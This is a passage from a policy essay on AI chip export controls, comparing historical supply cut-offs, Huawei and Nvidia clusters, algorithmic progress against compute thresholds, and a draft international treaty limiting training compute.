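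Soviet buyers also evaded the controls by getting computers through middlemen or with the help of spies, though they bought some legally under licence. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. The computers that did arrive gave engineers something to study, but Soviet factories struggled to make the parts reliably in large numbers. East Germany had the same trouble with a one-megabit memory chip, which it unveiled as a prototype in 1988 but never managed to mass-produce.

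CoCom's controls caused only part of this lag, and their effect is hard to separate from that of central planning. Soviet factories had little reason to please their customers, and engineers who copied an old design were behind from the start. Without the controls, the Soviet Union could have bought better computers, but it might still have been poor at making them.

### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

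Two features explain much of the difference: whether the buyer could turn to another seller, and how complex the input was to make.

| Input | Another seller? | How complex to make? | How long replacement took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas | Several | Simple, for countries that have gas | Months, through imports and savings |
| Hydrogen fluoride | A few | Hard to purify, but a domestic company already knew how | About six months for domestic supply |
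| EUV photoresist | A Japanese joint venture in Belgium | Very complex | Months for imports; domestic supply of all photoresists still incomplete after five years |
| Rare earths | Almost none at first | Known chemistry, but slow to build mines and refineries | About three years for the first large new source; still incomplete |
| British cotton yarn | Smugglers | New machines, but already in use in France | Up to twelve years to build an industry |
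| Western computers | Smugglers and limited licensed sales | Very complex and improving quickly | Roughly eight years for the first IBM copies; never caught up |

How bad the first year is depends mostly on whether there is another seller. Complexity matters more for how long it takes to make the input independently, and a head start can matter even more than complexity. Soulbrain's product, for example, was extremely pure, but the company was already close to making it.

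Six inputs in five episodes are too few to test these patterns properly. They are also not a random sample, because researchers were drawn to famous cases and Gholz and Hughes picked theirs deliberately. Two of the modern cut-offs ended or eased within months. Japan got through two months without Chinese rare earths, but that is weak evidence of how it would have fared in a second year.

The cases also differ in what "replaced" means. Germany found new sellers and remained an importer, while France built an industry. Nearly all the cases look quick if "replaced" only means that the buyer avoided an economic disaster. For a rule that depends on a chokepoint, the relevant test is whether buyers can get the same thing without the controlling government's permission. By that test, replacement looks slow for rare earths and photoresist.

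### Which cases chips resemble

AI chips share some features with the cases where the input was replaced quickly. Chinese developers have had stockpiles, smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad and domestic processors that can do part of the work. Renting is much like BASF's solution of importing ammonia made with foreign gas instead of importing the gas. But most sellers of the best chips depend on TSMC, and the US foreign direct product rule reaches all of them. A German gas buyer could buy from Norway instead, but a Chinese buyer cut off from Nvidia cannot legally get an equal chip from AMD.

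Etching and cleaning tools are closer to hydrogen fluoride, because Chinese companies already make them and can expand and improve as Soulbrain did. High-bandwidth memory is more like photoresist, because a Chinese company has begun to make it but is far from meeting demand.

EUV lithography machines have the features of the slowest cases. Only one company sells them, and they are more complex than anything in the table. China has no existing product to scale up. The allies have also coordinated their restrictions, as CoCom's members did, so a buyer refused by one government cannot simply turn to another country.

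But China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. It has a huge commercial electronics industry, engineers with experience at the leading foreign companies, and domestic fabs whose customers complain when chips do not work. Like France under the blockade, it also has a protected home market in which weak producers can learn. Juhász cautions against applying the French case to the present because multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world so easily (American Economic Association, 2017). That should help a country catch up faster than France did, but export controls try to stop this kind of movement.

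Chips also differ from gas and rare earths because they keep improving. Norwegian gas in 2023 was as good as Russian gas in 2021, but a Soviet copy of a 1964 IBM computer was obsolete when it left the factory. A country that replaces its chip supply late therefore falls behind its rivals, but it can still exceed a fixed limit on computing power, just as the Soviet copies could still run the programs IBM had written for the originals.

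## Can older chips and better methods stand in for restricted ones?

A developer without the best chips can connect more of the weaker ones or find methods that need less computing power, and Chinese companies do both. Extra chips can make up for weak ones in a single large training run, but China would need far more chips than it has to match American computing power overall. Better methods are a greater threat to rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, because each year a developer can do more with the same amount.

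### More chips instead of better ones

Thousands of chips can share the work of training a model, so using more chips can partly make up for using weaker ones. According to Huawei, its deputy chairman, Eric Xu, has said that the company aims to meet demand this way, with large clusters of chips made on the process nodes available in mainland China.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 much faster Blackwell chips. The first five rows below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The remaining rows are calculations for a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume.

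| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one system | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 terabytes | 13.8 terabytes |
| Electricity | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Systems needed for the run | 143 | 238 |
| Chips needed for the run | 55,000 | 17,000 |
| Electricity needed for the run | 80 megawatts | 35 megawatts |

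One Huawei system has 1.7 times the computing power of one Nvidia system but uses 3.9 times the electricity, so it needs 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put this ratio at 2.5 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

The extra electricity would cost little compared with the chips. Power cost about $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, so the extra 45 megawatts would add about $5.5 million over the 90 days. The chips would cost $1.1 billion if each Ascend cost $20,000, Epoch AI's assumption for the newer 950. China can also supply the power. Patel and colleagues point out that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has, and conclude that it is short of chips rather than electricity.

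The Huawei cluster's main drawback is that it needs more than three times as many chips and twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is the part China has most trouble making. The 910C also relied heavily on foreign parts, so although the CloudMatrix shows what Huawei can do with a large stock of chips, it doesn't show that China can make them alone.

Huawei has supplied enough chips for some very large runs. More than 750 CloudMatrix systems were in commercial use by mid-2026, according to company figures in 陶 (2026), *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. These systems contain at least 288,000 chips, about five times as many as the run in the table needs, but they belong to customers in more than 20 industries.

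### Networking and failures

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data does no work. Nvidia's 72 chips sit close enough to communicate over copper wires, which work well only over about a metre. Huawei's chips fill 16 racks, so they communicate over optical links, with 6,912 transceivers to convert electrical signals to light and back. The transceivers cost money, use power and sometimes break.

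In the CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, which Epoch AI says is too many for all of them to communicate at full speed. Data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and some AI models make this easier. But Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the whole system performs.

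More chips also mean more failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A cluster of 32,000 chips, each half as powerful and just as likely to fail, would stop about every hour and a half. Developers limit the damage by saving their progress often and restarting quickly, as Meituan learned to do on its Chinese cluster.

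### The newest comparison

Huawei showed a 1,024-chip version of the Atlas 950 in Shanghai in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* gives the full system's speed as 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1.2 quintillion for a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei's full system is therefore 6.7 times as fast but has 114 times as many chips.

Nvidia's chips have clearly improved faster than Huawei's. About three Ascend 910Cs matched one Blackwell, but it takes 17 Ascend 950s to match one Rubin. The two comparisons use different kinds of arithmetic, so the gap has not grown exactly fivefold. In 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models, it takes about 25 Ascend 950s to match one Rubin. Nvidia says that 1,008 Rubin chips can do 50.4 quintillion 4-bit operations a second, about three times as many as Huawei's 8,192 chips.

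Huawei has announced a successor, the Atlas 960, which will connect up to 15,488 chips. But larger systems do not give China more chips in total, and in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. It can build a few clusters for leading models, but Chinese companies cannot make up for weak chips everywhere at once by connecting more of them.

### How quickly methods improve

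Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from data. If it takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model this year and 10<sup>25</sup> to train an equally good one next year, the rate of algorithmic progress is 10 times a year.

Published estimates vary widely:

- About 3 times a year: Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023, and considered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a similar 3.5 times from a different method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several other estimates of 3 to 4 times.
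- About 10 times a year: This is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers all stages of training and gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.
- 16 to 60 times a year: MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and asked how quickly it became cheaper to match an ability that some model already had. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.

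The data behind all of these estimates are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have few models to compare over time. Some developers also train their models to do well on the tests, which exaggerates progress. The MIRI estimate is the most relevant to a threshold, but it comes from trend lines fitted to a small number of models over two years.

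Progress may have sped up in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Better methods may explain only part of this. A LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute at once. If so, the pace should slow again.

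### What three years do to a threshold

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations because it considers the models they produce dangerous. The table shows what it would take to train an equally capable model three years later.

| Yearly rate of progress | Reduction over three years | Operations needed | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10<sup>26</sup> | 43,000 |
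| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,600 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10<sup>23</sup> | 43 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1, for only 18 days |

At the low rate, the government could keep up by lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but it would then have to regulate many more companies. Meituan, a delivery company, has already trained a model with more than twice that much compute. At the high rate, no control on chip sales could work, because a single chip would be enough.

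The highest rate probably can't last for three years. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in very small training runs, but by a factor of 26 in runs about 30 times larger. If many improvements work like this, they help less as the training run needed for a given ability shrinks. Progress towards training a dangerous model on one chip would therefore slow.

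Experiments on training data support the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, or only 1.9 a year. But their largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run, and they did not test the later stages of training.

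Even the low rate of progress, a tripling of training efficiency each year, would weaken the US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad. The rule lets a Chinese company use about 760 H100s at one data centre without a licence. After three years at that rate, 90 days on those chips could be enough to train a model that takes about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, half the threshold in the revoked US executive order.

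A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. Better pretraining methods would not weaken a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of training rather than the compute used. But chip suppliers cannot observe a model's loss, so controlling supply would do little to enforce the limit.

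A limit on loss would also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss: GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability, and o3 scored 149. A developer that reached a limit on pretraining would have good reason to put more work into reinforcement learning.

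### Splitting a training run among sites

Developers can also train one model at several sites. Each site trains its own copy on different data, and the sites occasionally exchange and combine their updates to the model. The main difficulty is that the internet is far slower than the links inside a data centre.

Developers can reduce the delay from slow connections between sites by having the sites exchange their copies of the model less often. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and takes up about 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange copies after every step, they spend 94% of their time waiting. If they exchange copies only once every 500 steps, they spend 3% of their time waiting. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from each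 step.

The start-ups Ansari describes trained small models this way, but Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing better techniques in 2026. The frontier companies want to connect their own huge data centres, but a developer trying to hide a training run could use the same research.

A developer that stayed below the US limit of about 760 H100s at each site would need 57 sites for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This would break the rule if the sites worked as a unit, but enforcement would require someone to detect it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model threefold each year, then after three years the developer could train an equally good model at three sites. Splitting a run and using better methods are therefore much more effective together than either alone.

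Barnett suggests internet providers could look for the data transfers between sites, but thinks a competent developer might disguise them. Governments could also lower the number of chips a site may have without monitoring, but would then have to inspect many more sites.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's answers are often much better training material than ordinary web pages, so the new model can learn the same skills with less compute. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, and a leading model today has many more abilities to transfer.

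Distillation probably explains some of the fast progress of developers who are catching up. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 model within months and with less training compute, but the match does not show how much of the saving came from distillation. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

More recent evidence is indirect. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. This forecast would make sense only if Chinese developers now benefit from distillation, but it does not separate that benefit from the effect of chips.

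A developer can distil only a model that somebody else has already trained, so the method is better for catching up than for taking the lead. To restrict distillation, companies have to watch for customers who collect huge numbers of answers from their models. Controlling chip supply does not help with this, and once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can stop others from distilling it.

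### Who gains most from better methods

The usual reply is that better methods also help the developers with the most chips. If an American company has 25 times as much compute as a Chinese one and a new method makes both ten times as efficient, the American company still has 25 times as much. Epoch AI similarly argues that a method that let Huawei's chips work with slower memory would also ease Nvidia's memory shortage.

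Some methods favour the larger developer even more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one 4 times as efficient, which would widen the gap between developers training at those two scales by a factor of 3.6. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that developers have needed a lot of compute to discover and test the largest past improvements. The companies with the most chips are therefore likely to find new methods first, although others can copy them after publication.

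Models also need compute after training, to serve their users. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model the size of Meituan's, with 48 billion active parameters, needs about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, serving them would take at least 3,700 H100s. If each person's AI agent used a million tokens a day, that would rise to 370,000 H100s, equal to more than 40% of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. A country short of chips might therefore train an excellent model and still be unable to offer it widely.

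### Falling behind or reaching a dangerous ability

This reply is convincing if a rule is meant to keep one country ahead of another. It is much weaker if the rule is meant to stop anyone from building a model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, because such a model is just as dangerous when better ones exist elsewhere.

Suppose again that a leading developer has 25 times as much compute as a follower. If the follower gets no more chips but learns of every improvement, it can train a model as good as the leader's current one after:

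- 2.9 years, if methods improve 3 times a year
- 1.4 years, if they improve 10 times a year
- about 9 months, if they improve 60 times a year

By then the leader will have a better model, so the follower may be no closer to the frontier. But the follower will have every ability the leader has today, including the dangerous ones. If it also gets more chips, it will need less time.

Chip controls can therefore delay the development of a given dangerous AI ability but cannot prevent it indefinitely. The delay may still be valuable if governments use it to prepare, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

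To make the delay much longer, governments would also have to slow improvements in methods. Barnett proposes restricting research that makes AI training more efficient, and says governments could check compliance by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so it might be hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But states may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, and interviews would help little if AI systems did the research themselves.

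## Does using a chokepoint speed up its replacement?

Critics often argue that export controls backfire, because a country that loses a foreign supplier has more reason to build its own. Domestic makers gain customers who can no longer buy abroad, and the government has a stronger case for subsidizing those makers. The customers have to accept a worse product, but making it gives domestic firms the practice they need to improve it.

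The effect on buyers may matter most in China. In 2018 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import. According to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, the articles blamed much of the dependence on Chinese companies, which preferred trusted foreign suppliers to untested domestic ones. Each fab had good reason to be cautious, since a bad machine reduces its output. But while every fab waited for another to go first, Chinese toolmakers could not learn what was wrong with their machines. A foreign export ban pushes fabs to try domestic machines, which lets the toolmakers find and fix the faults.

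People use "backfire" for claims of very different strength:

1. Denial makes the target try harder.
2. Denial brings forward the date when the target can do without the foreign supplier.
3. Denial leaves the country that imposed it worse off than if it had kept selling.

The first claim is plausible, but it does not imply the third. Suppose China would have replaced foreign AI chips by 2040 without controls and will do so by 2035 with them (both dates are invented). Controls that began in 2022 would restrict China's supply for 13 years, but the United States would lose its leverage five years early. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much those 13 years matter and whether the United States would have used its leverage in the late 2030s.

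### What China was already doing

Defenders of the controls reply that China decided to replace foreign chips long before the controls began. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The first US controls on the whole country's access to AI chips came in 2022. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that China has spent tens of billions of dollars, with uneven results.

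China's production of older kinds of chip supports this reply, because the controls mostly did not cover them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half of the world total. Chinese makers achieved this without a foreign ban to protect their market. But CSIS also finds that Chinese buyers now choose domestic chips of these kinds partly because the government tells them to, partly because the chips have improved, and partly because they fear that the next round of controls will cover foreign ones. The threat of controls can therefore encourage replacement even where no controls have been imposed.

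The controls seem to have made Chinese fabs more willing to try domestic lithography machines, and several were testing them by 2026. Before the controls, China had the money and the plans but few willing customers.

Denying tools also slows the replacement effort that denying chips encourages. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei's manufacturer can't make enough chips for them if it is denied lithography machines. The tool ban likewise sends customers to Chinese toolmakers, but lithography is the step that takes longest to replace.

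Huawei is also short of memory and already has more customers than it can serve, so more orders would not increase this year's output. A guaranteed market can still attract investment in future capacity, but the extra demand created by the controls helps Huawei less now than it would if the company had chips it could not sell.

### Why a small alternative matters so much

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why a country would build an alternative before anyone cuts it off. In their model, a dominant country threatens to withhold an input unless foreign companies give it something, such as money or political concessions. A company will give up no more than it would lose by refusing. If it would earn 10 billion yuan with the foreign input and 4 billion without it, it will concede at most 6 billion. A domestic substitute that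 let it earn 7 billion without the foreign input would halve that to 3 billion, even if the company never bought the substitute.

The dominant country takes the whole difference, so the company ends up with 4 billion yuan whether it complies or refuses. The company's government therefore gains nothing by making the foreign input more profitable, but it does gain by raising what the company can earn without that input. An outright ban makes this incentive at least as strong, because no concession would restore the supply.

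In the model, a government might also restrict a foreign product that its own companies want, because some products improve as more people use them. Huawei's software, for example, gets better when more developers find its faults, but each developer who chooses Nvidia considers only their own work. In the simplest version of the model, every government subsidises the domestic alternative and shuts out the foreign one completely, which leaves all of them poorer than if nobody had used coercion. Beijing's refusal of most of Nvidia's H200s is a milder case of the same policy.

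A dominant supplier's power depends heavily on the last few percent of the market. If a country controls a share ω of the foreign supply of an input and withholds it, Clayton and colleagues calculate that the cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining foreign suppliers rises by a factor of:

[1 ÷ (1 − ω)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution again, this time between rival suppliers of the same input. If σ is 2, the exponent is 1 and the results are easy to work out:

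| Share of supply withheld | Increase in cost |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times |
| 55% | 2.2 times |
| 45% | 1.8 times |

A rival that takes ten percentage points of the market from a dominant supplier reduces the damage from a cutoff by two-thirds if the supplier had 95%, but by less than a fifth if it had 55%. The effect is much weaker when products are easier to swap, which is measured by σ. With σ at 6, the value the economists use for ordinary goods, the increases at market shares of 95% and 85% are only 1.8 and 1.5 times. They use 1.78 for financial services, and nobody has a firm figure for AI chips.

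This formula probably exaggerates how quickly a small chip supplier would weaken American power over China. It assumes that buyers can get as much as they want from the remaining suppliers at an unchanged price, but Huawei could not suddenly serve all of Nvidia's Chinese customers. The model also covers only the medium run and leaves out the time needed to build new capacity, which is the main difficulty for chips.

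The formula fits small countries better. Clayton and colleagues argue that another provider with 10% of the market can be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to resist most of the pressure. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but a tenth of Huawei's output would be enough for two simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For now, Chinese buyers want every chip Huawei makes. Once China has some to spare, a Gulf state that dislikes American conditions could buy from Huawei instead. The chokepoint could therefore stop working on smaller countries well before China can meet its own needs.

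### What studies of earlier controls found

To show that a control sped up replacement, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the control. The available studies do this for individual companies, but not for China's chip industry as a whole.

The best-known study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, 2024), covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value as a result. An earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reports that the suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not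 target. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, suppliers avoided new Chinese customers too, for fear that these would pass restricted technology on. This caution gives Chinese competitors a larger protected market than the US government meant to create.

bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) presented the study as proof of what its headline claimed. But a fall in share prices measures what investors expected American companies to lose, which is different from how much sooner China will make its own chips. The losses would help China catch up if they led American companies to do less research, as the think tank CEPA fears, but that would need separate evidence.

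*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the backfire argument. It examines a 2007 US rule that required licences for goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for China's military. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The economists compared Chinese companies that had been importing goods in the 59 controlled categories with those that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference in how they changed after 2007 shows the effect of the rule.

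| Outcome | Change for companies that had imported controlled goods |
|---|---|
| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The rule led the companies to do more research, and private companies accounted for most of the increase. The companies also filed more patents on subjects unrelated to the controlled goods, which suggests that their research went beyond copying what they had lost. But imports from other countries replaced less than half of those they had lost, and they sold slightly less than they would have without the rule.

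Their Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly. Patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 0.07 per supplier, or one more for every 14 suppliers, which was a 361% increase from a low base. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014. A company that had tried to replace an American product and failed by then would not appear, so the surviving suppliers may look more inventive than the whole group was.

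Some results depend on the method. When the economists matched each affected company with a similar one, the increase in patents was still statistically significant, but the increase in research spending was not. A stricter method, which needed complete records and so used far fewer companies, left most of the results uncertain. When choosing the 18 categories, the US government also considered how useful each was to the military and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the choice was not random.

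Even a perfect version of this comparison would miss some effects that matter for chips. If the Chinese government had responded to the rule by subsidising research everywhere, both groups would have gained and the comparison would not have shown the increase. If engineers had moved from unaffected companies to affected ones, the study would have counted some relocated research as new. The data end in 2013, so they don't cover the chip controls or the decade it might take to turn a patent into a reliable product. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology.

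Trade figures for the chip industry itself are more recent but harder to interpret. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study that found that US chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, while China's share of the global industry grew by 18% between 2017 and 2023. Klement concludes that the bans mainly moved profits from American companies to foreign ones. That is plausible for chips with many makers, but most of the period came before the October 2022 controls, and China's share might have grown faster without any controls.

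Klement also points to the Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese chip that appeared 11 months after the new restrictions of October 2022. However, SMIC was already making 7 nm chips before those restrictions, and it made the phone's chip with imported lithography machines. The phone is better evidence that the controls on chipmaking tools came late and left gaps than that they prompted a breakthrough.

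Within the chip industry, though, China has made the most progress with older chips and simpler tools. If being denied a technology were the main cause of progress, China should have come furthest with EUV lithography, which it has never been able to buy. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments prefer to restrict what is hardest to replace. But it does suggest that progress depends more on how difficult the technology is than on how badly China wants it.

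Controls on products that are not chokepoints are the most likely to backfire. In August 2026, the US-China Business Council surveyed members who were waiting for export licences, and 82% said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order (Khalid, 2026, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*). The members want faster licences, so they may exaggerate. But where they are right, the control gives a competitor the sale and denies China very little.

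The controls have probably increased China's efforts to replace foreign supply and brought replacement somewhat closer for simpler products. The evidence does not show that China will have its own EUV machines sooner, or that it has more computing power today than it would have had without the controls.

### Selling, restricting or waiting

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models two possible US policies. In one, Chinese companies may rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws its licences for the H200. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

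| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Restrict strictly | 17 times | 5 times |

These are a research firm's scenarios, but they allow a rough test of the backfire argument. If the argument is completely right, renting computing power to China keeps Chinese production growing slowly, while strict controls make it grow quickly. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy. If strict controls speed up Chinese production by any less than this, they give the larger lead. That comparison may not hold after 2030, because China would own its supply under strict controls, whereas the United States could still cut off computing power it rented out.

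Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others favour selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. They argue that if Chinese developers can use Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing programs for CUDA, and Huawei will have less money and fewer users to help it improve. American companies can also spend the revenue on research. Renting out chips preserves that dependence better than selling them, since nobody can take back a chip that is already in Beijing.

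Selling chips to China to keep it dependent works only if Beijing accepts that dependence. Scissors (2026), in *US-China*, argues that Huang ignores Xi Jinping's demonstrated intention to make China less dependent. The H200 episode supports this argument, because Beijing protected Huawei's market when Washington offered to allow sales. A supporter of sales could reply that Beijing was reacting to earlier American bans and would ease this protection if supply were reliable. That reply would be wrong if Chinese companies could buy freely for several years and Huawei's funding and output still grew as fast as before.

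**Restricting tools but selling chips** would, in theory, slow replacement, because Chinese fabs could not expand easily and Chinese buyers would have little reason to put up with worse domestic chips. This policy makes most sense for someone who wants to keep the chokepoint for as long as possible and worries less about what China does with the chips now. It would do little to enforce a rule against dangerous training runs, because it supplies the computing power for them.

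The controls also burden toolmakers. Asia Society points out that chipmaking equipment is one of the few parts of the industry where American companies still do advanced manufacturing, and expects the controls to cripple those companies. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned before the October 2022 controls that restricting older tools would hurt American companies and might do little to slow Chinese innovation. The clearest sign that such critics were right would be a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips in quantity, at a reasonable yield, on mostly Chinese machines.

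The case for **restricting both** is strongest if the next few years matter much more than the following decade. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve times. Many supporters of this policy expect AI systems to begin building their own successors soon, which could make a temporary lead decisive. Some also want American developers to slow down for safety, and think this is possible only if China slows down too.

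In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner recommends combining targeted limits with investment at home. People who want strict controls to delay China during a short, critical period could agree with all of this. They should change their minds if AI progress proves gradual, or if Chinese chip and memory production starts to follow the faster path well before 2030.

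Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country can gain by binding itself to use less coercion, for example through an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, so its power lasts longer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the United States to be ready to use such power by threatening trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement on slowing AI. They expect China to reject any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place.

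Holding the chokepoint in reserve matters most for international limits on AI, which would need it to still exist when governments agree on them. Using it now to compete with China may weaken it before then. But China has already faced several rounds of controls, and a promise of restraint would be hard to believe after Washington's reversals over the H20. The leverage would also shrink while in reserve if China kept investing anyway. China introduced its quota for domestic chipmaking equipment within weeks of the November 2025 truce, though the truce is a weak test of restraint because the main chip controls stayed in force.

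## Could a country rebuild chip supply in secret, against an international limit?

Countries have mostly rebuilt chip supply openly, to escape another government's export controls. An international limit on AI development would give some of them a reason to do it in secret. With today's technology, no country is likely to hide an entire advanced chip industry for long. But a government that wanted to cheat might not need a secret industry, because it could hide existing chips or divert new ones from a fab that inspectors know about.

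### The kind of limit at issue

MIRI, the institute where Barnett works, fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and has drafted an example of a treaty to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

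- **Training:** Nobody may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model. Runs of more than 10<sup>22</sup> need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- **Existing chips:** Within 120 days, owners must place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared data centre that inspectors can monitor.
- **New chips:** Inspectors track each AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
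- **Research:** Members restrict research that would make dangerous models cheaper to train.

The limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in the revoked US executive order. Training Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took more than eight times the limit. An owner could keep at most sixteen H100s outside a monitored data centre, and they would need about two years to reach the limit.

Concentrated supply makes the third rule practical, and the third rule makes the second one easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored data centre, inspectors only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement begins. If tracking failed, the coalition could stop production altogether, because it would have so few fabs to close. Most AI chips are made with TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, which Scher and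 colleagues believe only two or three plants can run.

The draft also lets the coalition cap the number of AI chips made each year. Without a cap, a member could legally build up a large stock, leave the agreement and train a forbidden model before anyone could respond.

### How a hidden fab might come to light

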